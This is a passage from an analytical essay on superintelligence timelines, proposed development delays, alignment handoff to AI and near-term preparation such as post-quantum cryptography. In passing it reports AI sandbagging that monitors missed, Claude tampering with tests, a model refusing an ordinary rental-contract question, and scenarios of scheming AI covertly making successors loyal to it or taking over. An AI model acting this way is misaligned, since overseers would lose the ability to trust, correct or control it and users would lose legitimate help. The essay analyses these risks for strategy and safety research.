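Part of the contrast may come from how slow the earlier years were. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On gw's account, the company then fixed the problem and benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and from computing power it hadn't been able to use well. Such a catch-up would make loss fall steeply without much help from AI, and the steep fall would end once OpenAI had caught up. Ord worries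 that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

Loss is also a poor measure of what the later stages of training contribute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss can also fall quickly while capability stays on its old trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss data. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

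The evidence has moved towards early arrival since Ord gave his 1 in 5, though it doesn't establish that superintelligence will arrive in 2027. Someone who still gives the next two years only a few percent now has a lot of contrary evidence to account for. In the example above, a researcher who accepted the November forecasts would move from the row that gives 2027 a 25% chance towards the one that gives it 50%. She should be ready to move back, since the AI Futures Project's own forecast shifted by about a year in three months.

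### What if governments delayed superintelligence?

In July 2026, the same group proposed a plan to prevent the outcome it now expects. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal among the major powers, including a verified slowdown by the US and China. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and share everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the plan as a proposal rather than a prediction. It faces a gridlocked US Congress and tension with China, and Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development have already criticised it.

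A delay would have two opposite effects on research begun today. Long projects would have time to finish, but AI would also have longer to become good at the same research and make the human work unnecessary. Take a project that needs eight years. Suppose it would finish in time in half of all futures without a deal, and in every future with one. If it consists of proving theorems, the chance that AI doesn't do the work first might be 20% without a deal and 10% with one. The project then keeps 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of its value without the deal and 1 × 0.1 = 10% with it, so the delay makes no difference. If it consists of conceptual work that AI is slower to take over, the chance might fall only from 50% to 40%. The project would then keep 25% of its value without the deal and 40% with it. (All these percentages are invented.)

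If the delay were dependable, though, the eight-year project could start as late as 2032 and still finish by 2040. Only a project that needed most of the years until 2040 would have to begin now. Nobody can count on the delay yet, so a field that postponed such work in the hope of a treaty would also be taking a risk.

Direct superintelligence research that helps set limits on AI development would become more urgent. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and refuse to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Before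 signing a deal, negotiators need at least provisional answers about which measures to use and what a company must be able to show before it builds a system far more capable than its staff.

### What could researchers finish in time?

Early arrival is easier to believe in now than it was in 2025, and the leverage argument is plausible for researchers who can start at once. But neither premise supports a project that would finish too late. If AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, a theory that takes ten years will arrive after the intelligence explosion is over. Taylor and MacAskill think the best work for short timelines includes detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques. So the more convinced researchers are that superintelligence is near, the less reason they have to start a long theoretical programme on it, unless they also expect a delay.

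Researchers who expect superintelligence soon may choose different short projects from those who expect a slow transition. A team testing whether next year's model reports its own errors could focus on errors in alignment research, since that model may help to align its successor. The team could also check whether the model still reports errors honestly when it recognises a test.

There might also be time for some theory if people leave the proofs to AI. A theorist could spend 2027 defining unsafe behaviour precisely enough for AI to work on the proofs. AI would have to be available for the work, and the developer would have to wait for the result.

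A world like today's has a practical advantage, which is that many people in AI safety work at the leading companies or collaborate with them. Taylor and MacAskill note this, and expect these people's influence to shrink if governments take over AI projects or the lead passes to China. Researchers preparing for 2027 can find out now what those companies would need and in what form. Mowshowitz's warning still applies when they choose projects. Good definitions would still be useful if superintelligence came in 2038, but instructions written for the current staff of two companies probably wouldn't be.

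## Is it reasonable if superintelligence behaves unlike the systems before it?

Definitions and tests that researchers develop on today's models will be useful later only if more capable systems behave in similar ways. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution doubts they will. He expects AI to change sharply as it overtakes the people who supervise it. People would most need the lessons of earlier systems at that point, but the change would make those lessons least reliable.

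People who argue from this to direct superintelligence research often run three claims together:

1. AI will behave very differently once it is above human level.
2. People will get only one attempt at making such a system safe.
3. Research done now, before any such system exists, would improve that attempt.

The first two claims explain why superintelligence might be dangerous, but not what to do about it. Someone who accepts them and rejects the third should try to stop or delay superintelligence instead of studying it. Someone who accepts only the third has less reason to hurry, since developers could learn by trial and error.

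### What might change above human level

In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 29 June 2026, Irving said he thought full superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years, though it could take ten or twenty and he hoped it would. He was most unsure whether AI would stay much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that need judgement. He thought companies could close that gap without a breakthrough, by buying or generating training data for one kind of task after another.

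He calls the change he expects a "phase shift". Supervisors can usually tell whether a model weaker than themselves has done good work, and can correct it when it hasn't. As models overtake their supervisors, the models have to supply more of the feedback that trains their successors. This could go well if they are already good enough to improve each successor's behaviour. If they aren't, each generation could be slightly worse than the last without its developers noticing. Nobody has evidence from after this shift, because today's models still fall short of people in important ways.

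Irving's distrust comes partly from training models himself. In about 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model trained mostly to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team trained it on some poetry, it still gave inoffensive answers to factual questions, but it readily wrote racist poems.

Reed suggested that a much more capable model wouldn't make that mistake. Irving conceded that generalisation may improve as models do, but he didn't want to rely on it. He said Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently refused to help with an ordinary question about his rental contract because it treated the question as a possible cyberattack. Both stories show that training can miss a whole kind of situation, but not that anything special happens at human level. In both cases, a person could easily see what had gone wrong.

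His example from the board game Go is closer to the change he has in mind. A Go model that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one. Human supervisors also have a fixed strength. If a model keeps training to win their approval after it has become more capable than they are, it may learn to produce work that looks good to them whether or not it is good.

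*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is more hopeful. It is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades. The reply notes that models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow instructions about programming or in other languages. This is probably because the models already had the general concept of following an instruction and so needed little further training.

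The author also argues that no one has to cross the whole gap at once. AI of about human ability could build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, which would then build the next one. No system would have to align another system vastly smarter than itself, and the effort available for supervision would grow as the systems became more capable.

Irving describes much the same process, so the disagreement is about whether errors shrink or grow from one system to the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 20 steps to reach strong superintelligence and no system repairs an earlier system's faults. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives all 20 is about 82%. At 95% per step, it falls to about 36%. Dividing a large change into small ones is only safe if every step is extremely reliable, or if later systems correct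 the mistakes of earlier ones.

In the days of GPT-4, the software engineer Steve Newman wrote *Intermediate Superintelligence*, about the period when AI modestly exceeds people at nearly all economically meaningful tasks. He expected this period to last for years, if not decades, because progress in AI also depends on computing hardware and slow experiments, which greater intelligence can't replace. People would practise managing systems smarter than themselves, and some systems might misbehave badly enough to make governments act, but not badly enough to do permanent damage. Newman thought people could try to predict what happens in this period, but perhaps not what happens far beyond it.

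The forecasts of November 2026 suggest the period could be much shorter than Newman expected, but his argument still matters for what researchers choose to study. Irving's phase shift would happen at the start of intermediate superintelligence, when AI first becomes more capable than its supervisors. A researcher who believes in the phase shift has good reason to study that transition, and much less reason to study systems that are as far above people as people are above mice.

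### Is there only one attempt?

Irving thinks failures of ability and failures of alignment have very different consequences. If training produces a weak model, the developer eventually notices and trains it again. Irving says one version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached an apparently superhuman rating by playing against itself, but a human player then beat it easily and the team fixed the fault. But a seriously misaligned superintelligence might take control before anyone could retrain it.

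Irving imagines that each new model has a 20% chance of being weak and a 20% chance of taking over the world. Weak models are a nuisance, since the developer needs 1.25 attempts on average to get a good one. But if the takeover risks are independent, the chance of getting through five models without a takeover is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So "only one attempt" is slightly misleading, because people might build several superintelligent systems safely, but they wouldn't get another attempt after a takeover.

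MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) adds that many alignment problems don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so people would have to solve them on the "first critical try". MIRI compares this to deciding whether to give someone great power. You would learn little from how they used power in a board game if they knew you were watching. Similarly, testing an AI system that has no real chance to take over may reveal little about what it would do if it had one.

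Others think developers will get a warning. A researcher writing on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025 argued that if an early AGI system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably detect this in time. Developers could then correct the system and try again, and might get by without a deep theory of how it works. Detection has had mixed results so far. Automated audits have exposed many faults in current models, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance. That behaviour wasn't catastrophic, so it is weak evidence about whether developers would also miss something far worse.

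*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* questions MIRI's comparison. An AI system that helps to train its successor might have a chance to seize power, for example by secretly making the successor loyal to itself. But it would have to disobey instructions on a research task much like the ones it was trained on, which is a far more familiar situation than being put in charge of an army and told to do whatever seems best. This reply works well against the worry that good behaviour will break down in a strange new situation, but less well against a system that has been scheming all along, because such a system would have followed instructions in training only while it had nothing to gain by disobeying. The paper accepts that AI might scheme by default, but treats the question as open.

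MIRI's argument is also hard to use in favour of theoretical research. MIRI says that a theory of intelligence could in principle use a system's behaviour in training to predict how it will behave once it has power. But it says people could properly test the theory only once, on a system able to take over, and so it sees very little prospect of such a theory working in practice. If failure is irreversible, a correct theory is extremely valuable, but it is also very hard to know whether a theory is correct.

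### Can people leave the problem to trustworthy AI?

Someone who accepts the first two claims may still hope that AI of about human ability will solve the problem before anyone builds superintelligence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives the example of 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed. They would do more than 8,000 researcher-years of work in a month.

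Some alignment researchers object that people can't safely hand the work over to AI until they have solved the problem themselves. In an online exchange, one participant pointed out that AI could produce research that looks fine on a quick review but is wrong, and that people would have to align the first system so that its more powerful descendants stayed aligned. According to this participant, these two difficulties already make up the core of aligning superintelligence, so anyone who could deal with both and hand over safely would have done the hard part already.

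A critic commenting on the hopeful essay similarly wrote that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks, but that people can at least check automatically whether it has tampered with the tests. When AI proposes a change to another AI system, it is much harder to tell whether the change makes that system more obedient or helps it avoid oversight.

The author replied that the first system wouldn't need to be much smarter than people, or do much more work than people could evaluate. It might only need to be trustworthy on research tasks that take a human expert a year. People could then ask it to build a system they could trust with two-year tasks. To check the successor's judgement, the first system could collect difficult forecasting questions from the past, keep the answers hidden from the successor during training, and use them to score its predictions. This would let a weaker system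 supervise a stronger one, at least on questions that already have answers.

The fullest reply to the handoff objection is Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Ryan Greenblatt published in February 2026. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, so the first ones don't have to be perfect. People could keep doing whatever these systems did badly, such as choosing a strategy, until later systems could take over. He would hand over to systems with only slightly more than the minimum ability needed, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme.

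Greenblatt tentatively estimates that, given a good start, these systems would have an over 90% chance of managing the risks, even if their developer had a lead of only about a month. But he assumes that people have dealt with scheming separately. He also warns that a rushed handover "poses huge risks", and he isn't sure how easy it is to get into the basin. The critics mostly doubt that people could make a good start, so an estimate that assumes a good start does little to reassure them.

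The objection shows that people need some way to recognise bad research before they rely on AI to do research. It is less convincing as an argument that they need a complete solution first. A patient who finds a trustworthy surgeon doesn't need to know how to operate. Similarly, a trustworthy AI system could work on the remaining problem or warn people that it couldn't solve it. However, surgeons have track records, and AI systems have none in aligning superintelligence.

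*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* suggests a way to build a partial record. Developers could keep everything from after 2020 out of an AI system's training data, then test whether the system forecasts better than people and discovers the key results of major research fields. Success would be good evidence of the system's judgement on questions that have since been answered, but weaker evidence about superintelligence and little evidence about whether the system's aims were good. If the handoff objection is right, some difficult work has to happen early, but much of it would be on how to judge AI researchers and their results, which doesn't require a theory of strong superintelligence.

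### What Resolution plans to do

Resolution was set up to do direct superintelligence research on a large scale, and plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. Its grant from the funder Coefficient Giving guarantees $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. According to its launch post, all of its research bets could fail, and it is pursuing several at once because none is highly likely to succeed alone.

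Irving says the aim is to "buy the future", which means getting evidence about superintelligence before it exists. AI companies do this mainly by training the most capable models they can and studying them. Resolution wants to add mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce a problem that will become serious only later.

A mathematical model might represent a superintelligent system as a huge collection of rules of thumb that work well but that nobody can fully explain. Researchers could then ask whether a method of supervision would still reward the system for honest answers. Irving says nobody can prove that any method now in use would do so, even in a toy setting.

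Another would reduce modern training to a simple loop in which a model learns from text, generates data and trains on the results. Irving would like the loop to reproduce strange effects researchers have already seen. In one, a model trained to favour owls writes out lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to favour owls too. If it did, researchers could use the loop to predict which training methods preserve good behaviour and which let bad behaviour spread.

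Irving also suggests an experiment on how much a model's final behaviour depends on the path its training takes. Researchers would train a small model many times, changing the training at points where it could go either way, and save perhaps 1,000 intermediate versions. They would use these to build a branching map of how training leads to good or bad behaviour. They could then look for warning signs that a model is approaching a branch, where extra care would help most.

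Resolution also hopes to prove that some training methods are safe given enough training time and data. It doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, only under simplifying assumptions, and it wants to bring actual training closer to those assumptions. Someone would still have to judge whether actual training was close enough to them.

### Would research done now help?

An older experiment gives some support to the third claim. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who arranged debates between people about the answers to physics problems. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one, in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. The dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither debater could find. If the honest debater said the argument probably had a flaw, the dishonest one could demand to know where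 it was.

This problem of "obfuscated arguments" could affect any method in which AI helps people to judge AI. Current models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, so experiments on them may not show how serious the problem will become. Barnes still found it in an experiment that used people in place of AI systems that could argue well, and a theoretical account came afterwards. Irving says there is still no good solution, so finding an obstacle early doesn't guarantee that anyone will overcome it in time.

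Finding obstacles may still be more realistic than proving safety. A safety proof depends on its assumptions holding for the real system, while a counterexample only has to describe a plausible failure. Irving wants Resolution to publish and celebrate such negative results, as complexity theorists do when they prove that a whole family of techniques can't settle a famous problem. A company could respond by dropping a method, and a government could treat the result as a reason to slow AI development. Resolution stayed independent of the AI companies partly so that it could speak out if it found only obstacles.

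Some people also have general doubts about theorising so far ahead. Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar don't trust reasoning backwards from a good distant future to decide what to do this year. In the discussion of Nate Soares's essay *A note about differential technological development* (2022), one reader complained more broadly that people reason badly from first principles without feedback from reality.

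Irving replies that a theory of superintelligence might work without the details of the system's design, just as a theory of steel beams doesn't need a theory of atoms. This is a reasonable hope, but engineers trust their theory of beams because they have loaded many beams until they broke. Research on the transition to superhuman ability can get some feedback from human debates and small models, but research on systems well beyond that transition gets almost none.

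MIRI accepts the first two claims but doubts that a well-funded crash programme on alignment would find a solution. It thinks too few experts can recognise a sound proposal, and that many people would have strong incentives to oversell their own proposals. MIRI can easily imagine the work taking several generations of researchers. It therefore wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence until people know how to align it.

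Some doubts come from inside Resolution. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announces work on the basic theory of agents, including what concepts are and when one agent should trust another. Its author expects this research, and most other safety work, to achieve little if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race towards it. Irving also wants AI development to slow down now, and both see theory as work to pursue alongside a slowdown.

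A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates how much depends on the third claim, that research done now could prevent a disaster. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI's behaviour changes sharply and, if it does, a 50% chance that a failure is irreversible. The chance that both claims hold is then 30%. If research done now has a 20% chance of preventing a disaster in that case, its overall chance of preventing one is 6%. If it has a 2% chance, the overall chance is 0.6%. Becoming certain of the first two claims would raise the estimated value of the research only about threefold, while raising the third figure from 2% to 20% would raise it tenfold.

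### Serial and parallel research

Soares gives an argument for starting early that doesn't require knowing what the solution will look like. He imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years means failure, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work get done in exchange.

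Soares expects observing existing AI systems to be mostly parallel work, which many people can do at the same time. He thinks developing theories and concepts takes more serial time. A field often builds on a slightly wrong framework until a younger generation learns it well enough to see what is wrong and replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many brilliant people join at the end.

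Other researchers question how fixed the serial part is. A reader of Soares's essay pointed out that engineering has sped up greatly in wartime, though Soares's side replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the means to divide, coordinate and combine the work. Those means can improve, as with Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project make good use of more computing power at once.

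AI can also shorten serial work by thinking faster. Suppose superintelligence is *T* years away, and that AI able to do the serial work exists only for the last *W* of those years but works *s* times as fast as people. Researchers who wait for it can complete *sW* human years of successive steps. Those who start now can add the *T* − *W* years before it arrives. For a project that needs *D* years of successive steps, an early start therefore makes the difference between success and failure only if

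$$sW<D\le(T-W)+sW$$

The calculation below, which Soares didn't make, shows which projects his argument supports. It uses the tenfold speed from the hopeful essay and the thirtyfold speed that Greenblatt thinks possible. The dates are invented.

| Years until superintelligence | Years with AI able to do serial work | AI's speed | Serial years completed by waiting | Serial years completed by starting now |
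|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | none | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 10 times | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 30 times | 7.5 | 10.25 |
| 15 | 1 | 10 times | 10 | 24 |
| 30 | 1 | 10 times | 10 | 39 |

One of Soares's 25-year pieces can be finished only in the table's last row, and only if people start now. If superintelligence is three years away, the piece can't be finished in any of the cases, so believing in long serial research and believing Irving's forecast don't support each other. The table is also based on the assumption that AI's speed can fully substitute for human time. Fast thinking won't shorten an experiment that has to run for six months, and nobody knows whether it can replace the change of generations that Soares describes.

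Irving is betting that the missing mathematics is shallow. He thinks few people have tried to find the right definitions, and that strong theorists using AI for the proofs could solve some of the problems within six months or a year. This fits his forecast much better than 25-year steps do. But if a problem is shallow, AI might also solve it quickly later. The case for doing this work now is therefore strongest where AI is slow to find good definitions, or where companies need the answer before they commit to a way of training superintelligence.

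## What is lost if the years before superintelligence are neglected?

A theorist who spends 2027 looking for those definitions can't spend it securing software or advising a government. AI could do a lot of good or harm in the years before superintelligence, for example by speeding up medical research or helping someone build a biological weapon. Events in this period will also affect who holds power when superintelligence comes, what people believe about AI, and which tools they have for dealing with it. For example, a government that collapses in 2028 can't regulate superintelligence in 2031. Someone who cares mainly about the far future might give little weight to a few years of ordinary benefits and harms, but these effects on what comes next are harder for them to dismiss.

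### Two ways the world could change first

In a silent intelligence explosion, superintelligence arrives before AI has changed much else. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* describes two alternatives, one of which is a "turbocharged economy". In this scenario, AI systems carry out larger and larger tasks, growth picks up in many industries, and people learn by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. Research speeds up but still needs human researchers, and the intelligence explosion starts only later. Some people become extremely rich while many others lose their jobs.

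By the time superintelligence arrived, AI would be a much bigger political issue than it is today. Plans that need strong political support, such as a coordinated slowdown, might become realistic. But governments might have fallen behind the companies they are supposed to regulate, and quite different groups might be in power. Forethought thinks the years before then could leave society richer, used to handling advanced technology and more willing to pay for safety. They could also produce a growing unemployed class, secretive decisions by small elites, and wars set off by new technologies. People could make the better outcome more likely by writing technical and legal rules for human-level AI agents and trying to stop power from concentrating.

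On the other path, "epistemics first", AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Companies and governments build it into the systems people already use, until it largely determines what people see and whom they trust. If these systems are honest and accurate, a minister in 2030 might understand the situation better than any expert does now, and large groups might be able to make agreements that they can't reach today. If the systems are misleading, the minister could be badly wrong, and so could their advisers. Forethought recommends finding ways to measure which tools deserve trust, and avoiding plans that depend on today's decision-making processes.

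Either path could undo a plan made for today's world, such as a licensing scheme that relies on a government agency with 300 expert inspectors. After five years of very rapid growth, AI companies might have hired all the inspectors at ten times their salaries. If the agency instead had five years of excellent AI advice, it might need only a dozen people.

Forethought thinks that knowing which changes will come first would help people choose what to do at least as much as knowing when AGI will arrive, and that far fewer people have studied this question. But the order is hard to predict. Forethought notes that even an optimistic 1991 argument for hypertext publishing, the idea behind the web, included the prediction that reaching as many people as television would take "a long time, perhaps never".

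### Can people change the order?

Forethought suggests that people may be able to influence the order as well as predict it, by investing more in some uses of AI than in others or by helping society adopt some sooner. If a silent intelligence explosion is fairly likely but not certain, they might avoid it by speeding up uses of AI that contribute little to building superintelligence. Tools for forecasting, checking arguments and coordinating large groups are good candidates, because people could use them on whatever problem came next.

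In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI isn't a single technology, and that it is far from inevitable which projects get major investment inside AI companies. Funders can't do much about the pace of coding agents, because companies already spend enormous sums on them. But a tool that helps two rival governments verify each other's compliance with a treaty has few paying customers, so a modest grant might bring it forward by a year.

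Better planning tools would also help AI companies plan their research on more capable systems, so it's unclear how far anyone could speed up the tools without speeding up those systems too. Adoption time is another difficulty. Forethought notes that smartphones and automated translation went from niche to everyday products in less than a decade, which is fast by historical standards but much too slow if the forecasts of November 2026 are right.

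MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility of starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers make more of the available software improvements now, fewer will remain when AI takes over the research, and the fastest stage might be less extreme. This would give people more time during the explosion but less time before it. Anyone who thinks people are badly unprepared has reason to reject this trade-off.

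### Why not leave these problems to superintelligence?

MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously an obvious objection to preparing for anything except alignment. The objection is that other problems can wait, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make people's work on them irrelevant, while an aligned one will solve them better than people could.

They accept this objection in many cases. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, another year of searching for drugs by hand will help only until it does. They would mostly leave nanotechnology for later too, although they want at least a few people to develop expertise in it. But they think the objection fails in several situations.

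Some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because an AI-driven takeover is easier when people who already have power are helping. Others couldn't use superintelligence to undo the seizure if the group controlled it. People may be able to postpone other problems until more capable AI can help. For instance, countries could agree not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System until they have worked out how to govern what the probes reach.

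People may also have to act early on problems that will arise later, because the rules that will govern them are already taking shape. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a poor new agreement could still be in force after an intelligence explosion.

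Other preparations take a long time. Superintelligence might draft a treaty in a minute, but governments would still have to negotiate and accept it. A president elected in 2028 could be in office for the whole of an intelligence explosion, so voters would have to choose that leader before it began. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's technological change in a world where everyone was awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. A tenfold speed-up would have a similar effect, because people would still think at their usual pace. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

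Early work can also determine whether the people who need AI's advice get it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the most powerful public models. If that remains true during an intelligence explosion, officials facing the hardest decisions may have some of the worst advice. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff beforehand. Even a few months' head start could be valuable when AI is doing a huge amount of work each month.

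Most of these arguments concern treaties, elections and institutions, so they give diplomats a stronger reason to start early than they give theorists. They respond to people who think alignment is the only thing worth working on now, and they don't establish that this other work is more important than alignment.

### A certain fifth or a one-in-five chance of everything

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China could promise that whichever got there first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

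A guaranteed fifth and a 20% chance of everything both give an average share of 20%. The guarantee is worth more only if the first fifth of a vast fortune matters more to a country than the last fifth. One way to represent this, which they don't use, is to set the value of a share equal to its square root. Controlling everything is then worth 1, and controlling a fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45. Suppose the weaker country has a 20% chance of winning, the stronger has an 80% chance, and the loser gets nothing.

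| | Value of racing | Value of an 80–20 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker country | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | √0.2 = 0.45 |
| Stronger country | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | √0.8 = 0.89 |

Both countries do better by signing before either has won. Once the stronger one has won, sharing would lower the value of its outcome from 1 to 0.89, so it has no selfish reason to agree.

The opportunity would shrink before it disappeared. If the stronger country became 95% sure of winning, it would reject an 80–20 split, because the split is worth 0.89 to it and a 95% chance of winning is worth 0.95. It would still gain from a 95–5 split, which is worth about 0.97 to it. The weaker country would therefore get a worse deal the longer it waited. Similarly, within a country, nearly everyone has a reason to support strict limits while nobody knows who could use AI to seize power. The likely winners will oppose those limits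 once they know who they are.

A country that valued every additional bit of power equally would gain nothing from such an agreement. The harder problem is holding the winner to its promise when nobody else is strong enough to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this very challenging and suggest that AI could help. It would have to help before the race was decided, which is one practical reason to care about the order in which people develop different uses of AI.

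### AI finds weaknesses in encryption

Events in 2026 offer some evidence on how useful early preparation is. In the months before December, AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the US government. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods are meant to withstand quantum computers, since a large enough one could break much of today's encryption. US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat from the AI discoveries.

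The operators had something to move to only because others had started work on it years earlier. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Steve Bellovin, recounts how the NSA changed its advice. In 2005 the agency urged people to adopt elliptic curve cryptography, a newer method. In 2015, worried about quantum computers, it told those who hadn't switched not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare for quantum-resistant methods instead. No standards for such methods existed, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an open process to develop them and released the first ones in 2024. The new AI discoveries don't affect these standards, and NIST (2026) remains confident in them.

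If NIST had started in December 2026 and again needed nine years, the replacements would have arrived in 2035. AI could help design and attack new methods faster. But cryptographers trust a method because it survives repeated attempts to break it, and organisations then have to install it everywhere. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a system bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migration to take several years and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, but few organisations have their money and staff.

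Some losses from delay are permanent. A later superintelligence could not restore the secrecy of a message that an adversary had already decrypted. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. Bellovin says the agency has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more.

People began changing their cryptographic methods to prepare for quantum computers, and that work also helped protect against discoveries made by AI. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI's new codebreaking ability had arrived at an excellent time because the world was already changing its methods. That month, Anthropic had used a model to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the finding affected no production systems, so people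 learned of the weakness before they depended on the scheme.

The preparations may not last. A separate set of Anthropic results in November included a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind two of NIST's standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. That makes it useless in practice, but the group expects someone to improve it soon. It advises organisations to build systems in which they can quickly replace any one method, and standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics. Organisations with such systems would have had less to fear from December's warnings, whichever method had turned out to be weak.

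### A flaw behind most websites

The October emergency over PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, is a clearer case of missed preparation. Researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In August 2026 the security firm Calif, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over machines that run PHP. Pearlman (2026) describes in *PHP2Shell* about ten weeks of secret work on a repair that changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Details leaked just before the official release.

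Whittaker found that mass hacking was largely averted, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. But Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, AI found the flaws before attackers did. That was lucky, because if attackers had found them first, the maintainers might have had to do ten weeks of repairs while websites were under attack.

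Earlier preparation would almost certainly have helped, because the maintainers could have fixed the bugs in 2024 without secrecy or haste. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes them as a small team, and a small team has good reason to put off bugs that nobody can exploit. To fix them then, the maintainers would have needed more staff, or a credible warning that AI would soon turn such bugs into working attacks. A funder could have paid for the staff, and researchers who study near-term AI could have given the warning, without any research on superintelligence.

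### What should young mathematicians do?

It is less clear how mathematicians could have prepared. After AI proved famous conjectures in 2026, someone starting a career in mathematics might reasonably wonder how much of the work will be left for people.

More research on AI's effects could have led universities to think earlier about how to train and employ mathematicians once AI could find difficult proofs, though it wouldn't have stopped AI from becoming good at mathematics. Funders could have created jobs where human judgement was still scarce, including in alignment theory, which needs people who can tell whether a formal definition captures what it is supposed to. Such jobs would let any young mathematicians who leave the subject help with research on superintelligence. Otherwise, many of the people best suited to that research may go elsewhere.

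### Losing influence gradually

Encryption and PHP both produced an emergency that people could see. In 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a danger that might never produce one. As MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise it, AI makes human participation less and less necessary to the economy, government and culture. People voluntarily hand tasks to more competent AI systems, and the combined effect is that they lose influence over all three.

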